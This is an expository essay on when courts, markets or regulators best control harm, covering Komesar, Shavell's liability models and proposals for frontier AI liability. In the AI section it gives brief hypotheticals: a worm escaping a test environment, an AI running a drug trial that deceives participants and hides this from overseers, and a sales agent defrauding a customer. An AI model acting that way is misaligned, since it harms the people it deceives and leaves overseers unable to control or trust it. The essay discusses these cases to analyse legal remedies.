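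Even an honest official has to learn from the people who come to see her, and if they all work for power companies, she will get a distorted picture. Komesar and Wagner distinguish three ways an interest group can get what it wants from an agency: supplying one-sided information, having unsympathetic officials replaced with sympathetic ones, and offering inducements such as bribes. Of these, only bribery requires a dishonest official. Scholars often call all three "capture", though buying off the people who enforce a rule is a separate problem.

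Companies may tolerate, or even encourage, rules so complicated that they have to pay experts to follow them, because the complexity hurts their opponents more. Suppose a new set of technical annexes costs $100,000 to analyse. The power company pays, but a residents' group with a budget of $60,000 gives up, and the company's other arguments then go unanswered.

The two-force model also helps explain why legislatures leave so much to agencies. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued that members of Congress hand over issues on which regulation would benefit many people slightly and cost a few people a lot, because voting on them is politically damaging. But if only the few had influence, members could vote against the regulation. Delegation makes more sense if the majority is watching the legislature but not the agency. Members can then please voters with a broad law on clean air and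 let power companies fight over the details at the agency, where few people will see. Companies can also lobby for cuts to the agency's budget.

Agencies do better when both sides have high stakes. In a dispute over a merger, competitors and the merging companies all hire experts, and each side claims to be defending consumers. Neither cares much about consumers, but the officials hear both cases. Similarly, when the US road-safety agency withdrew a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, the insurer State Farm, which paid for injuries, challenged the decision in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1983. State Farm acted for its own profit, but drivers and passengers also benefited.

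### Courts

Komesar identifies three connected features of courts: they are expensive to use, their judges are independent, and they are small. American federal judges serve for life, and Congress cannot cut the pay of a judge whose rulings it dislikes. Judges learn most of what they know about a case through formal procedures that let both sides respond. These protections make it harder for a company to influence a judge than to influence an official. They also make litigation so complicated that nearly everyone needs a lawyer.

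A resident who has lost $20 to soot won't pay a lawyer $5,000 to recover it. But the company has good reason to sue if an agency orders it to fit a filter, since each year of delay saves it $10 million. Residents who think the order is too weak may not be able to challenge it, because American courts usually expect challengers to have taken part in the agency's proceedings first. Komesar and Wagner therefore argue that judicial review can make agencies more biased, though many lawyers regard it as a cure for that bias.

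A class action, in which one case covers everyone with the same complaint, would give a lawyer reason to find the right chimney if she expected to receive a quarter of the residents' $20 million in claims. She would be a catalytic subgroup by herself. But no resident would spend $50 to check whether the lawyer had settled for too little.

Stakes can also change after an accident. Before anyone is hurt, each buyer has little at stake in a small risk from a faulty product. Afterwards, one buyer may have lost $400,000, and a lawyer will take the case for a share of the damages. Both sides then have high stakes, if the victim can show what caused the injury.

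Courts are small, which limits how much anyone can ask of them. *A Job for the Judges* (Komesar 1988) compares the budget of the US federal courts with the administrative costs of the rest of the federal government. In 1925 the courts spent about $19 million and the rest of government spent $424 million, or 22 times as much. By 1980 the figures were $564 million and at least $94 billion, more than 160 times as much. Budgets are a rough measure, since a single ruling can change how thousands of officials behave. Still, judges could seriously review only a tiny share of what government does.

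Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because every court system has a top court that settles disagreements among the lower ones. If that court had 30 members, each would write fewer opinions, but all 30 would have to discuss every case. The law professor Peter Swire, writing in the Wisconsin Law Review's *Thirty Years of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013), thinks courts are fairly good at deciding whether someone broke a rule in the past and much less effective at guiding the design of complex technology that changes quickly.

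### When each resident has 200 dollars at stake

Suppose instead that the soot costs each resident $200 a year, while the company's stake and the cost of learning about the soot stay the same. Learning about it could then be worthwhile, depending on what a resident can do with the knowledge.

She can act alone in the market. Learning costs $50 and a window filter costs $60, so she gains $90 in the first year. Here p is about 1, because her filter works whether or not her neighbours buy one. Taking part is now worthwhile for her, but if everyone does the same, the city spends $110 million that year to avoid damage that a $10 million filter on the chimney would have prevented.

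Getting the company to fit the filter is different, because everyone would get clean air, including those who did nothing. The inequality now holds only if p exceeds 0.25, and no ordinary resident can raise the chance of a new law by 25 percentage points. If a resident's letter raises that chance by one in 10,000, the letter is worth two cents to her. Residents therefore still have reason to free-ride, even though the stake is ten times larger.

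The increase still has some effect on elections. People who learned about the soot to protect their own homes already know whom to blame, and voting on that knowledge takes no extra effort. Newspapers also have more readers for the story. If 10,000 residents gave $10 each, they could hire an engineer to write detailed comments to the agency, but each donor would have the same air without giving. In court, $200 is still far too little to justify a $5,000 lawsuit. The class action was already attractive to a lawyer at $20 per person and is now worth ten times as much.

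### Numbers and complexity

Komesar argues that every institution works less well as the number of people involved and the complexity of the issue increase. *Understanding Institutions* (Brescia 2018) summarises the reasons. In markets, it costs more to find everyone involved, reach an agreement and check that they keep to it. Lawsuits with more parties and issues are slower and more expensive. Politicians may be unable to satisfy a divided electorate, which gives a powerful elite a chance to get its way.

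The speed of the decline varies. The invented figures below show how much of the possible gain from controlling smoke each institution fails to deliver.

| | Two neighbours | 500 households | A million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 5% | 60% | 95% |
| Court | 15% | 30% | 85% |
| Regulator | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The market is the best choice for two neighbours, the court for 500 households and the regulator for a million residents. The regulator performs worst in the million-resident case, where it wastes 60% of the possible gain, but the market would waste 95%. A critic who looked only at the regulator's record could report the 60% accurately and still be wrong to recommend returning the problem to the market.

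This is another reason to distrust single-institution analysis. When bargaining fails because a million people know little about soot, the same ignorance will weaken their influence over the legislature and keep them out of court. A serious fault in one institution should therefore make an analyst suspect similar faults in the others. The choice depends on how quickly each institution deteriorates, and an analyst can't work out those rates from the theory alone.

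### Land-use rules and compensation

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes someone's property, but the government usually owes nothing when a rule only lowers the property's value. Richard Epstein proposed that courts order payment in more of these cases. Whether they should depends partly on which bias led to the rules.

Suppose a town of 5,000 voters forbids building on a field. The owner loses $1 million, and each voter gains $100 from the view, or $500,000 in total. The owner has one vote, and the people who would have lived in the new houses have none. If the town had to compensate the owner, each voter would pay $200 for a view worth $100 and would probably reject the rule. Compensation would make the majority consider a loss it would otherwise ignore. Komesar expects majoritarian bias of this kind to be common in local zoning, where jurisdictions are small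 and homeowners easily understand what is at stake.

If the field were in a city with a million taxpayers, and a few developers wanted it kept empty because they owned building land nearby, compensation would cost each taxpayer $1 and few would ask why. The developers would get their rule at public expense, and a right to compensation would do little to restrain them.

A court could try to tell the two situations apart, but it would have to investigate the politics of each town, and there are far more zoning decisions than judges could examine. Leaving everything to local politics would leave the owner of the field unprotected. Komesar calls the choice a close call. Edward Rubin, a law professor who contributed to the Wisconsin Law Review collection, sees property as a tool for creating markets and not a natural right. He therefore suggests that the government need not pay when general legislation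 affects a group with access to the political process. This rule would save judges a great deal of work, but they would still have to decide whether a single landowner facing 5,000 voters has any useful access.

### Doubts about the theory

Rubin and Malcolm Feeley argue that lawyers need to study how institutions shape the thinking of the people inside them, and how those people reshape the institutions. Shaffer agrees that Komesar's focus on incentives is too narrow in this respect. Two agencies that hear from the same lobbyists may reach different decisions because one is staffed by engineers and the other by lawyers, each with settled habits. Shaffer thinks detailed study of particular institutions can fill the gap.

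Komesar and Wagner can reply that good motives don't remove bias. They cite evidence that officials try to do their jobs, and that judges of both parties try to protect the wider public, yet the problems persist. This reply is convincing for an agency that depends on companies for its information, but less so for courts. If life tenure protects judges from pressure, their own beliefs and training must explain more of what they do, so a theory that treats those beliefs as secondary will explain less.

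Komesar's broad categories also cover very different bodies. Brescia calls the division into government, markets and courts one-dimensional, and proposes seven further dimensions, including the level of government, how institutions depend on one another, and change over time. His example is *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 Supreme Court case in which states sued the federal environmental agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The states and the agency both belong to what Komesar calls "the political process", though they were on opposite sides of the lawsuit.

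This criticism does not undermine the variables, since an analyst can examine stakes and participation costs in a city council as well as in Congress. But every added distinction takes time to investigate, and Shaffer already worries that the framework has too many variables for a judge who must decide soon. Adrian Vermeule goes further and recommends one general approach to interpreting statutes instead of case-by-case comparison. A practical compromise is to divide a category only where its members differ enough in stakes or participation costs to change the ranking.

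Cause and effect are harder to separate, because participation shapes institutions and institutions also affect the costs of participating. When companies dominate an agency with complicated rules, the complexity may be a result of their dominance, a cause of it, or both. Komesar, as quoted by Shaffer, answers that law depends mainly on participation, which depends on its costs and benefits, and that the influence of rules on participation is secondary. This ranks the two influences without proving that the ranking is right. A researcher would learn more from an outside change, such as the closure of a city's only newspaper, which makes information harder to get without any change in the agency's rules.

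Even with complete figures, people can disagree about which bias is present. Shaffer gives the example of tariffs, which economists usually see as minoritarian bias because a small industry gains at the expense of many consumers. But removing a tariff can impose severe losses on a few workers to save everyone else a little, which looks like majoritarian bias. Governments could compensate the workers but seldom do.

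Suppose a tariff costs a million shoppers $20 each and saves 100 workers from losing $100,000 each. The stakes are the same as in the soot case, $20 million against $10 million, so Komesar's variables predict that the workers will campaign and the shoppers won't. The tariff should go if efficiency is the standard, but someone who gives extra weight to ruinous losses could accept these figures and still want to keep it.

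## When liability works better than regulation

Regulation leaves the choice of a safety measure to an official, whereas liability leaves it to the company, which may later have to pay for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four conditions that determine which works better:

- who knows more about the risk, the company or the public authority;
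- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause;
- whether it might never face a lawsuit, for example because the victims cannot tell who harmed them;
- what each system costs to run.

According to *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), liability works well when a man chops down a tree in his garden. He can see how close the tree stands to his neighbour's garage, and no agency could know this about every tree in the country. He can probably afford to repair a garage, and the neighbour will know whom to sue. The case for liability is weaker when a haulier carries explosives through a road tunnel, because everyone knows the danger and an explosion could cost far more than the haulier owns. Lawsuits also do little to control a chemical that causes cancer decades later, because the victims may never learn whether the cancer came from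 their workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes.

Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) developed this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Suppose 100 chemical plants each have a 1% chance of an accident in any year. Courts would deal with about one case a year, but inspectors would have to visit all 100 plants. If a lawsuit costs $3 million and an inspection costs $100,000, liability costs $3 million a year to run and regulation costs $10 million. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* recommends liability for very unlikely events for this reason.

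Shavell tentatively suggests that societies have roughly followed these conditions, leaving harm from falling trees to the courts and regulating explosives and carcinogens. He grants that interest groups have also shaped this pattern. The pattern is weak support for the theory, because an analyst with four conditions to choose from can usually find one that seems to explain whatever a society does.

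### When a company will take care

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It will pay for a precaution if

c < q × Δp × min(H, A),

where c is the cost of the precaution, q is the chance that a court will hold the company liable if an accident happens, and Δp is the fall in the probability of an accident. H is the harm an accident would do and A is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of H and A, since nobody can collect more than the company has.

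Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would do $100 million of damage. A safety system costs $0.6 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Expected damage falls by 1% of $100 million, or $1 million a year, so installing the system makes society better off by $0.4 million a year.

A firm with ample assets that is certain to be held liable installs the system, because spending $0.6 million saves it $1 million in expected liability. A firm with assets of $40 million does not install it, because it would save only 1% of $40 million, or $0.4 million. A firm that could pay the full $100 million but has only an even chance of being held liable does not install it either, because it would save only $0.5 million.

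In this example, a low q and a low A weaken the incentive to prevent accidents in the same way. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, question whether insolvency and victims' reluctance to sue always affect prevention alike, and in some cases they do not. Suppose a fire wall would cut the damage from an accident from $100 million to $50 million without making an accident less likely. At a 2% yearly risk, the wall is worth $1 million a year. The rich firm with an even chance of escaping liability would save $0.5 million a year, so it would build a wall that cost $0.4 million a year. The firm with $40 million would save nothing, because liability for an accident would take all its assets with or without the wall.

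### Firms that cannot pay in full

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such companies take too little care and are too willing to start dangerous activities. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose no more than $100 million.

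The problem is milder under negligence, a rule that makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. A careful company then avoids liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. If the court treats the safety system as reasonable care, the chemical firm with $40 million installs it to avoid an expected liability of $0.8 million (2% of $40 million). The rich firm with an even chance of escaping liability also installs it, to avoid an expected liability of $1 million. When liability is certain, negligence keeps a firm careful if it has at least $30 million in assets, while strict liability does so only if it has at least $60 million.

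Courts need more information to apply negligence than strict liability. As Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, strict liability only requires a court to observe the harm, but negligence also requires it to work out how much care was best and how much the company took. The negligence standard therefore cannot include a precaution that nobody outside the company can observe.

Negligence also allows too much dangerous activity, because a careful company does not pay for the accidents that still happen. With the safety system in place, the plant does an expected $1 million of damage a year. If the plant brings in $1.2 million a year before the system's $0.6 million cost, the owner keeps it open under negligence and earns $0.6 million. But the system and the remaining damage together cost society $1.6 million a year, so the plant would be better closed. A solvent owner under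 strict liability would close it. Regulation has the same weakness as negligence, since an owner who follows the rules pays nothing for the remaining harm.

Requiring companies to insure against liability can help. A firm with $40 million has little reason to buy $100 million of cover voluntarily, because $60 million of it would pay for damage the firm could never be made to pay for. If the law requires full cover, a fair premium is $2 million a year without the safety system and $1 million with it. The firm installs the system because spending $0.6 million on it saves $1 million in premiums. The premium also makes the firm pay for the expected harm, which discourages it from running a plant that is not worth the risk.

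But this works only if the insurer can see whether the firm has the system. If the premium is the same with or without it and the policy covers the whole loss, the firm gains nothing by installing it. An uninsured firm with $70 million in assets would install the system under strict liability, because it would save $0.7 million by doing so. In this case, compulsory insurance would make the firm less careful. Insurers can check whether equipment is installed more easily than they can judge how well a company trains its staff, so the effect of insurance depends on which precautions matter most.

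A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A $100 million requirement would exclude a firm with $40 million, even though the firm could easily afford the $1 million a year of expected harm. The government could also prosecute managers, or make parent companies or shareholders liable, which helps if they can control the firm. Regulation avoids the problem of assets if the authority can stop a plant from operating until it has the system.

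### One rule for different firms

A regulator often has to set the same rule for every firm because it does not know enough about each one. Suppose some of the 100 chemical plants are old, and fitting the safety system in them would cost $1.4 million a year. The system prevents only $1 million of expected damage, so each old plant that installs it wastes $0.4 million. New plants can install it for $0.6 million, a net gain to society of $0.4 million each.

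If f is the share of old plants, a rule that requires the system everywhere produces an average yearly gain per plant, in millions of dollars, of

0.4 × (1 − f) − 0.4 × f = 0.4 × (1 − 2f).

Under strict liability, the owners of old plants never install the system, because it costs more than they could ever save. Owners of new plants install it if they are solvent and likely enough to be held liable. The following table shows the total yearly gain for all 100 plants compared with no safety systems, before subtracting the cost of inspectors and lawsuits.

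| Share of old plants | Uniform rule | Liability, no new plant responds | Liability, half of new plants respond | Liability, all new plants respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $32m | $0 | $18m | $36m |
| 40% | $8m | $0 | $12m | $24m |
| 60% | −$8m | $0 | $8m | $16m |

If liability has no effect on anyone, the rule is better only when fewer than half of the plants are old. If half of the new plants respond to liability, the rule is better only when fewer than a third are old. If every new plant responds, liability does at least as well as the rule, whatever the share of old plants.

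Inspection costs lower these thresholds. If inspectors cost $100,000 more per plant than courts, the rule works better than a completely ineffective liability system only when fewer than 37.5% of the plants are old.

Courts can make the regulator's mistake too. If a court decided that reasonable care required the system at every plant, a solvent owner would spend $1.4 million on it to avoid $2 million in expected damages. Liability has an advantage over a uniform rule when owners use their knowledge to choose precautions, but it loses much of that advantage if a court holds every owner to the same standard.

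### When to use both

Shavell's model compares liability, regulation and a combination of the two. In it, firms differ in how much harm they could do, which they know and the regulator does not. Each firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The regulator knows only how harm varies across firms, so the best uniform standard is the one that would suit a firm of average danger. This makes safer firms spend too much and allows more dangerous ones to spend too little.

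In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, with every thousand-dollar amount equally likely. A firm that spends x dollars on precautions has an accident with probability e^(−x/10), so the best spending for a firm that could do h dollars of harm is 10 × ln(h/10). This comes to about $69 for the safest firm and $92 for the most dangerous. Average harm is $55,000, which gives a uniform standard of $86.12 when regulation is used alone. Shavell then tried three combinations of firms' assets and their chances of being sued.

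| Assets | Chance of suit | Better if used alone | Best standard when liability also applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the best arrangement combines liability with a low standard that requires them to spend $70 on precautions. The standard affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the others expect to pay damages and so spend more than $70 anyway. The regulator can therefore avoid burdening safe firms without letting dangerous ones become careless. When firms have assets of $60,000 and face a 50% chance of suit, liability is too weak to make any of them exceed the standard, so adding it to regulation gains nothing.

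Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about the danger that firms do not. In the version with assets of $80,000, firms expect a hidden source of harm to add $10,000 to the damage. If the regulator knows it will add $20,000, the best standard rises from $70 to $81. If the regulator knows it will add nothing, no standard is needed, because firms already overestimate the risk.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave another reason for combining liability and regulation. They argued that negligence liability alone works badly under uncertainty and that a safety standard can correct this. The standard should again be lower than if it were used alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed their argument in a comment.

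In the chemical plant example, uncertainty about a court's verdict can discourage the owner from taking precautions. Suppose the court understands the technology so poorly that, after any accident, a solvent owner has a 50% chance of being found negligent whether or not he had the safety system. With the system, he pays $0.6 million and expects damages of $0.5 million, a total of $1.1 million. Without it, he expects damages of $1 million, so he leaves it out. Now suppose a regulation requires the system, and breaking the rule raises the chance of a negligence verdict to 90%. His expected damages without the system rise to $1.8 million, so he installs it even if no inspector ever visits.

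### The proposals for frontier AI

Tort law, which lets people sue for wrongful injury without a contract, already applies to frontier developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose researchers ask a model to create a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company may be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions. But the paper gives tort law a subsidiary role, which is to fill the gap until governments regulate AI and to supplement regulation afterwards. Van der Merwe and her colleagues would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one.

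Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and, for risks too large to insure, punitive damages, which are payments beyond what is needed to compensate the victim.

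In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, who helped write the article Weil was answering, defends negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose models but considers liability inadequate without regulation. He describes American regulation of how companies develop and release these models as "anemic", even though California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents.

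### Who knows the risks of a model

Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. Weil adds that rules are good at spreading established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable models safe. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for new precautions. Weil thinks only strict liability provides this incentive, since negligence law requires only established practice.

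However, Shavell's basic model assumes that firms already know how dangerous their activities are, while AI developers have to find out. Ramakrishnan warns that liability may discourage them from investigating risks or disclosing what they learn. Records showing that a company knew about a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Strict liability reduces this problem because the plaintiff does not have to prove fault. But the punitive damages Weil proposes would depend on an estimate of how dangerous the model was, and a plaintiff could use the developer's test results to support a high estimate.

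Required testing and liability can each make up for a weakness in the other. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would do $1 billion of damage if the developer released the model. Releasing the model would earn $60 million, and a reliable test for the flaw costs $5 million. Releasing it untested produces an expected loss to society of $40 million. Testing it and releasing it only if it passes produces an expected gain of $49 million, which is 90% of the $60 million in earnings, or $54 million, minus the $5 million test.

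Now suppose the developer has only $100 million to lose. Under strict liability alone, it expects to make $50 million by releasing the model untested and $49 million by testing first, so it skips the test. If the law requires a test but imposes no liability, the developer can find the flaw and still make $60 million by releasing the model. With both a required test and liability, releasing a model known to be flawed would earn $60 million and lose $100 million, so the developer holds it back, even though it could pay for only a tenth of the damage.

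An agency that approves releases could achieve the same result if it required the test and understood the findings. Without the test, it would have to approve every such model, at an expected loss of $40 million each, or reject them all and lose the benefits of the sound ones. Approval therefore requires more expertise from the agency than a testing rule combined with liability does. Approval works better when the developer has so little to lose that it would release a model it knew was flawed.

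Developers may also be overconfident. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most willing to release models may be those that underestimate the danger most, so liability will affect them least. As a check, Weil would let a developer deploy a model only if it could persuade an insurer to sell it affordable cover, or investors to put up enough capital instead. Insurers would then be something like private regulators, and they too would need to understand the models.

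### Disasters too large to pay for

The strongest argument for regulation is that the possible harm may be large enough to make even a very rich company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. It is worth the money because it prevents an expected $1 billion in harm. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it would save only an expected $100 million by taking the precaution and would leave it out.

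Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deal with such risks, and proposes awarding punitive damages for them when a smaller harm occurs. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. A jury decides that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

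This would make developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can, but $2 billion is the right award only if a smaller accident is certain to happen and lead to a judgment. If the chance of this is one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer's expected payment to be $2 billion. As smaller accidents become less likely, the necessary award rises until it exceeds the developer's assets. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if such accidents are unlikely.

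The precaution in the example would halve the catastrophic risk and reduce a future punitive award from $2 billion to $1 billion. If the precaution left the chance of a near miss unchanged, the developer would pay $500 million for it only if a near miss leading to a judgment was more likely than not. The incentive would be stronger if the precaution also prevented small accidents, but Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do less to prevent large ones.

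American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He also points out that a regulator would have to estimate the same catastrophic risk before seeing how the system failed, which is a fair reply to the complaint that juries would be guessing. But a regulator's estimate can affect every developer before release, while a jury's has no effect unless developers expect it.

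Compulsory insurance does not remove the limit on payment, because insurers can also go bankrupt. An insurer with $50 billion and the developer with $100 billion could together pay at most 15% of a $1 trillion loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually demand a cap on their payouts and may be unable to price such an uncertain risk. They also report doubts about how much insurers supervise their clients. If no insurer will offer cover, a strict insurance requirement bans deployment by any developer that cannot raise the capital itself. That might be the right policy for some models, but the legislature would then be setting the acceptable level of risk through the amount of cover it required.

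Weil objects to using the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. The act limits the liability of American nuclear operators and requires them to insure up to that limit. He argues that such a cap can help compensate victims but weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe. The condition for taking care supports his argument, since a cap works like a reduction in a company's assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues had mentioned the act only as an example of how legislation can change liability rules. They are wary of broad legal protection for AI companies, including protection in return for meeting approved standards.

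If the concern is whether developers can pay for the harm they cause, the case for regulation is stronger than the case for liability when a catastrophe would come without warning. Punitive damages could make liability work for some other catastrophes, but only if smaller accidents reveal the danger in time and the developer can afford the awards.

### Harm that never leads to a judgment

Many victims of AI may not know they have a case. If a criminal uses a model to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if she does, the developer can blame the criminal, a company that modified the model, or others involved in supplying it. Courts may excuse a developer if they decide the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this with lawsuits over mass shootings, in which American states have taken different approaches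 to gunmakers' liability.

Strict liability would spare a plaintiff from proving that the developer was careless, but she would still have to show that its model caused the harm. Weil's proposals therefore raise q most when the model's role is clear. He accepts that lawsuits cannot deal well with election interference or political disinformation, and that some indirect effects will always escape liability. If a company publishes a model and its rivals respond by taking less care with their own, a court is unlikely to hold the publisher liable for the rivals' accidents. For this reason, Weil suggests that direct regulation of openly released models may be necessary.

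Ramakrishnan identifies gaps that judges could close within negligence law. Suppose a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer. The customer has lost only money, and negligence law usually does not require people to take care to avoid causing purely financial losses. The model is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it for fraud. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to take care that their models do not do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

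He also wants to make negligence easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, he thinks a jury should be able to infer negligence from the chatbot's behaviour, without evidence about how the company built it. This would make suing cheaper and settlements larger. California already bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

These changes would help most when an identifiable person suffers a visible harm, as in the first lawsuits against chatbot companies. They would do less for a million people who each lose $20, or for someone who never discovers the cause of her loss. Regulation can cover such cases because regulators can act without a complaint.

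### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because models can benefit people who never pay the developer. Suppose a model that finds flaws in software would earn its developer $5 million and save other people $20 million by making their systems safer. Criminals would use it to do an expected $10 million of damage, which no reasonable precaution could prevent. Society would gain $15 million if the model were released, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $5 million and would not release it. Under negligence, the developer could release the model if a court would consider that reasonable.

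Weil answers that governments should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. In the example, any subsidy above $5 million would make release worthwhile for the developer. This approach works better if the government can identify beneficial models and pay for them in time. Otherwise, negligence has an advantage because a court can weigh the benefits without a separate programme, although it has to judge them correctly. If the expected damage were $30 million, releasing the model would leave society $5 million worse off, and negligence would prevent this only if the court treated the release itself as careless.

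### The cost of regulating a few companies

Shavell's point about running costs applies less to frontier AI than to ordinary accidents, because there are so few developers. Inspecting ten of them at $50 million each would cost $500 million a year, half the value of the single precaution against a $1 trillion catastrophe. A regulator with only ten companies to supervise could also adapt its requirements to each one, which would reduce the waste from uniform rules. But it might not be able to hire people who can do this, and Weil doubts that agencies can keep up with the technology.

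Courts also have trouble keeping up. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or decades, and that most viable claims settle before one, so courts produce few rulings to guide developers. Weil would have legislatures set the liability rules in advance, because the expectation of having to pay changes a company's behaviour. That would remove much of the delay, but it would require legislation, as most regulation does. A legislature unable to agree on safety rules might find it easier to agree on who pays for harm, because it would not have to specify how developers should make their models safe.

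## When enforcement can be bought or captured

The chemical firms in the previous examples obeyed inspectors and paid whatever a court awarded, up to the limit of their assets. Real companies can also spend money to escape a penalty, by bribing or threatening officials, lobbying politicians, or hiring lawyers to delay a case until the other side gives up. Giving officials more power can make them harder to pressure, but they can also abuse that power.

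### Disorder and dictatorship

*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) describes the choice of institutions as a trade-off between two kinds of loss, disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is the loss that private people inflict on one another through theft, accidents, broken contracts and monopoly prices, including harm that goes unpunished because somebody bribed the judge. Dictatorship is the loss that the state and its agents inflict, such as by seizing property or writing rules that keep new competitors out of an industry. Corruption can add to either. A factory owner who bribes an inspector to overlook his smoke adds to disorder, while an inspector who invents a rule so that owners will pay him to waive it adds to dictatorship.

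Djankov and colleagues plot a society's losses from disorder against its losses from dictatorship. The institutional possibility frontier is the curve of the best combinations the society can reach. Along it, the society can reduce disorder only by accepting more dictatorship. Four ways of controlling business lie on the curve, in order of increasing state power: private ordering (competition, reputation and trade associations), litigation, regulation, and state ownership.

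Mixed arrangements lie in between. A securities law, for instance, can specify what a company must disclose and leave investors to sue if it doesn't. A precise rule makes their case easier to prove and leaves the judge less discretion, so a bribe can achieve less.

Both axes use the same units, so the best point on the curve is the one with the lowest sum. The curve just touches a line that slopes down at 45 degrees at that point, because every point on such a line has the same sum. The invented figures below compare an economy of small firms with one of large firms.

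| | Dictatorship | Disorder, small firms | Total | Disorder, large firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ordering | 0 | 50 | 50 | 120 | 120 |
| Litigation | 8 | 25 | 33 | 70 | 78 |
| Regulation | 22 | 14 | 36 | 30 | 52 |
| State ownership | 50 | 8 | 58 | 18 | 68 |

Litigation is best when firms are small, because replacing it with regulation would add 14 units of dictatorship and remove only 11 of disorder. When firms are large, the same change would remove 40 units of disorder, so regulation is best.

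Djankov and colleagues use the term "civic capital" for how close a society's curve lies to zero losses. They trace it to factors including culture, ethnic conflict, education, inequality and the technology of production. But a society with more civic capital does not necessarily need a different institution. If disorder rose by 20 units under all four institutions, every total would rise by 20 and the ranking would stay the same. The choice depends on the curve's slope, which is how much disorder each addition to state power removes. A free press and an open government strengthen the case for intervention by making it harder for officials to abuse their power, while effective market discipline and litigants of similar wealth weaken it.

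Nobody has measured such a curve in full. Djankov and colleagues accept that only empirical work can establish its slope, but they base their historical curves on general descriptions of each country. The graph is useful mainly as a reminder to count both kinds of loss.

### What it costs to escape a penalty

*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer 2001) models a firm's decision to fight enforcement. A judge or inspector gains something from enforcing the law, such as a promotion or a clear conscience. The firm can stop him by threatening him with a larger loss, such as an attack on his reputation, a complaint to his superiors or funding for his political opponents. If this costs the firm X, a penalty larger than X deters no more than a penalty of X, because the firm will spend X to avoid it. The cost of subverting enforcement therefore limits the effective penalty, just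 as the firm's assets do.

Consider again the chemical plant whose safety system costs $0.6 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If C is the cost of the system, p the chance that an inspector catches a plant without it, and P₁ and P₂ the chances of an accident without and with it, the smallest penalties that will make the owner install it are

regulation: C/p; negligence: C/P₁; strict liability: C/(P₁ − P₂).

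If the owner has a 50% chance of being caught, the regulator must set a fine of $1.2 million. Penalties under liability must be much larger, because the owner pays only after an accident. The penalty must be $30 million under negligence and $60 million under strict liability, which are also the amounts he had to own for each rule to keep him careful.

| Cost of escaping a penalty | Regulation | Negligence | Strict liability |
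|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| $20 million | Works | Fails | Fails |
| $45 million | Works | Works | Fails |
| $110 million | Works | Works | Works |

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that governments could save on enforcement by catching few offenders and punishing them very heavily. Glaeser and Shleifer criticise this proposal because a rarely imposed penalty has to be large to deter anyone, and firms will spend more to escape a large penalty.

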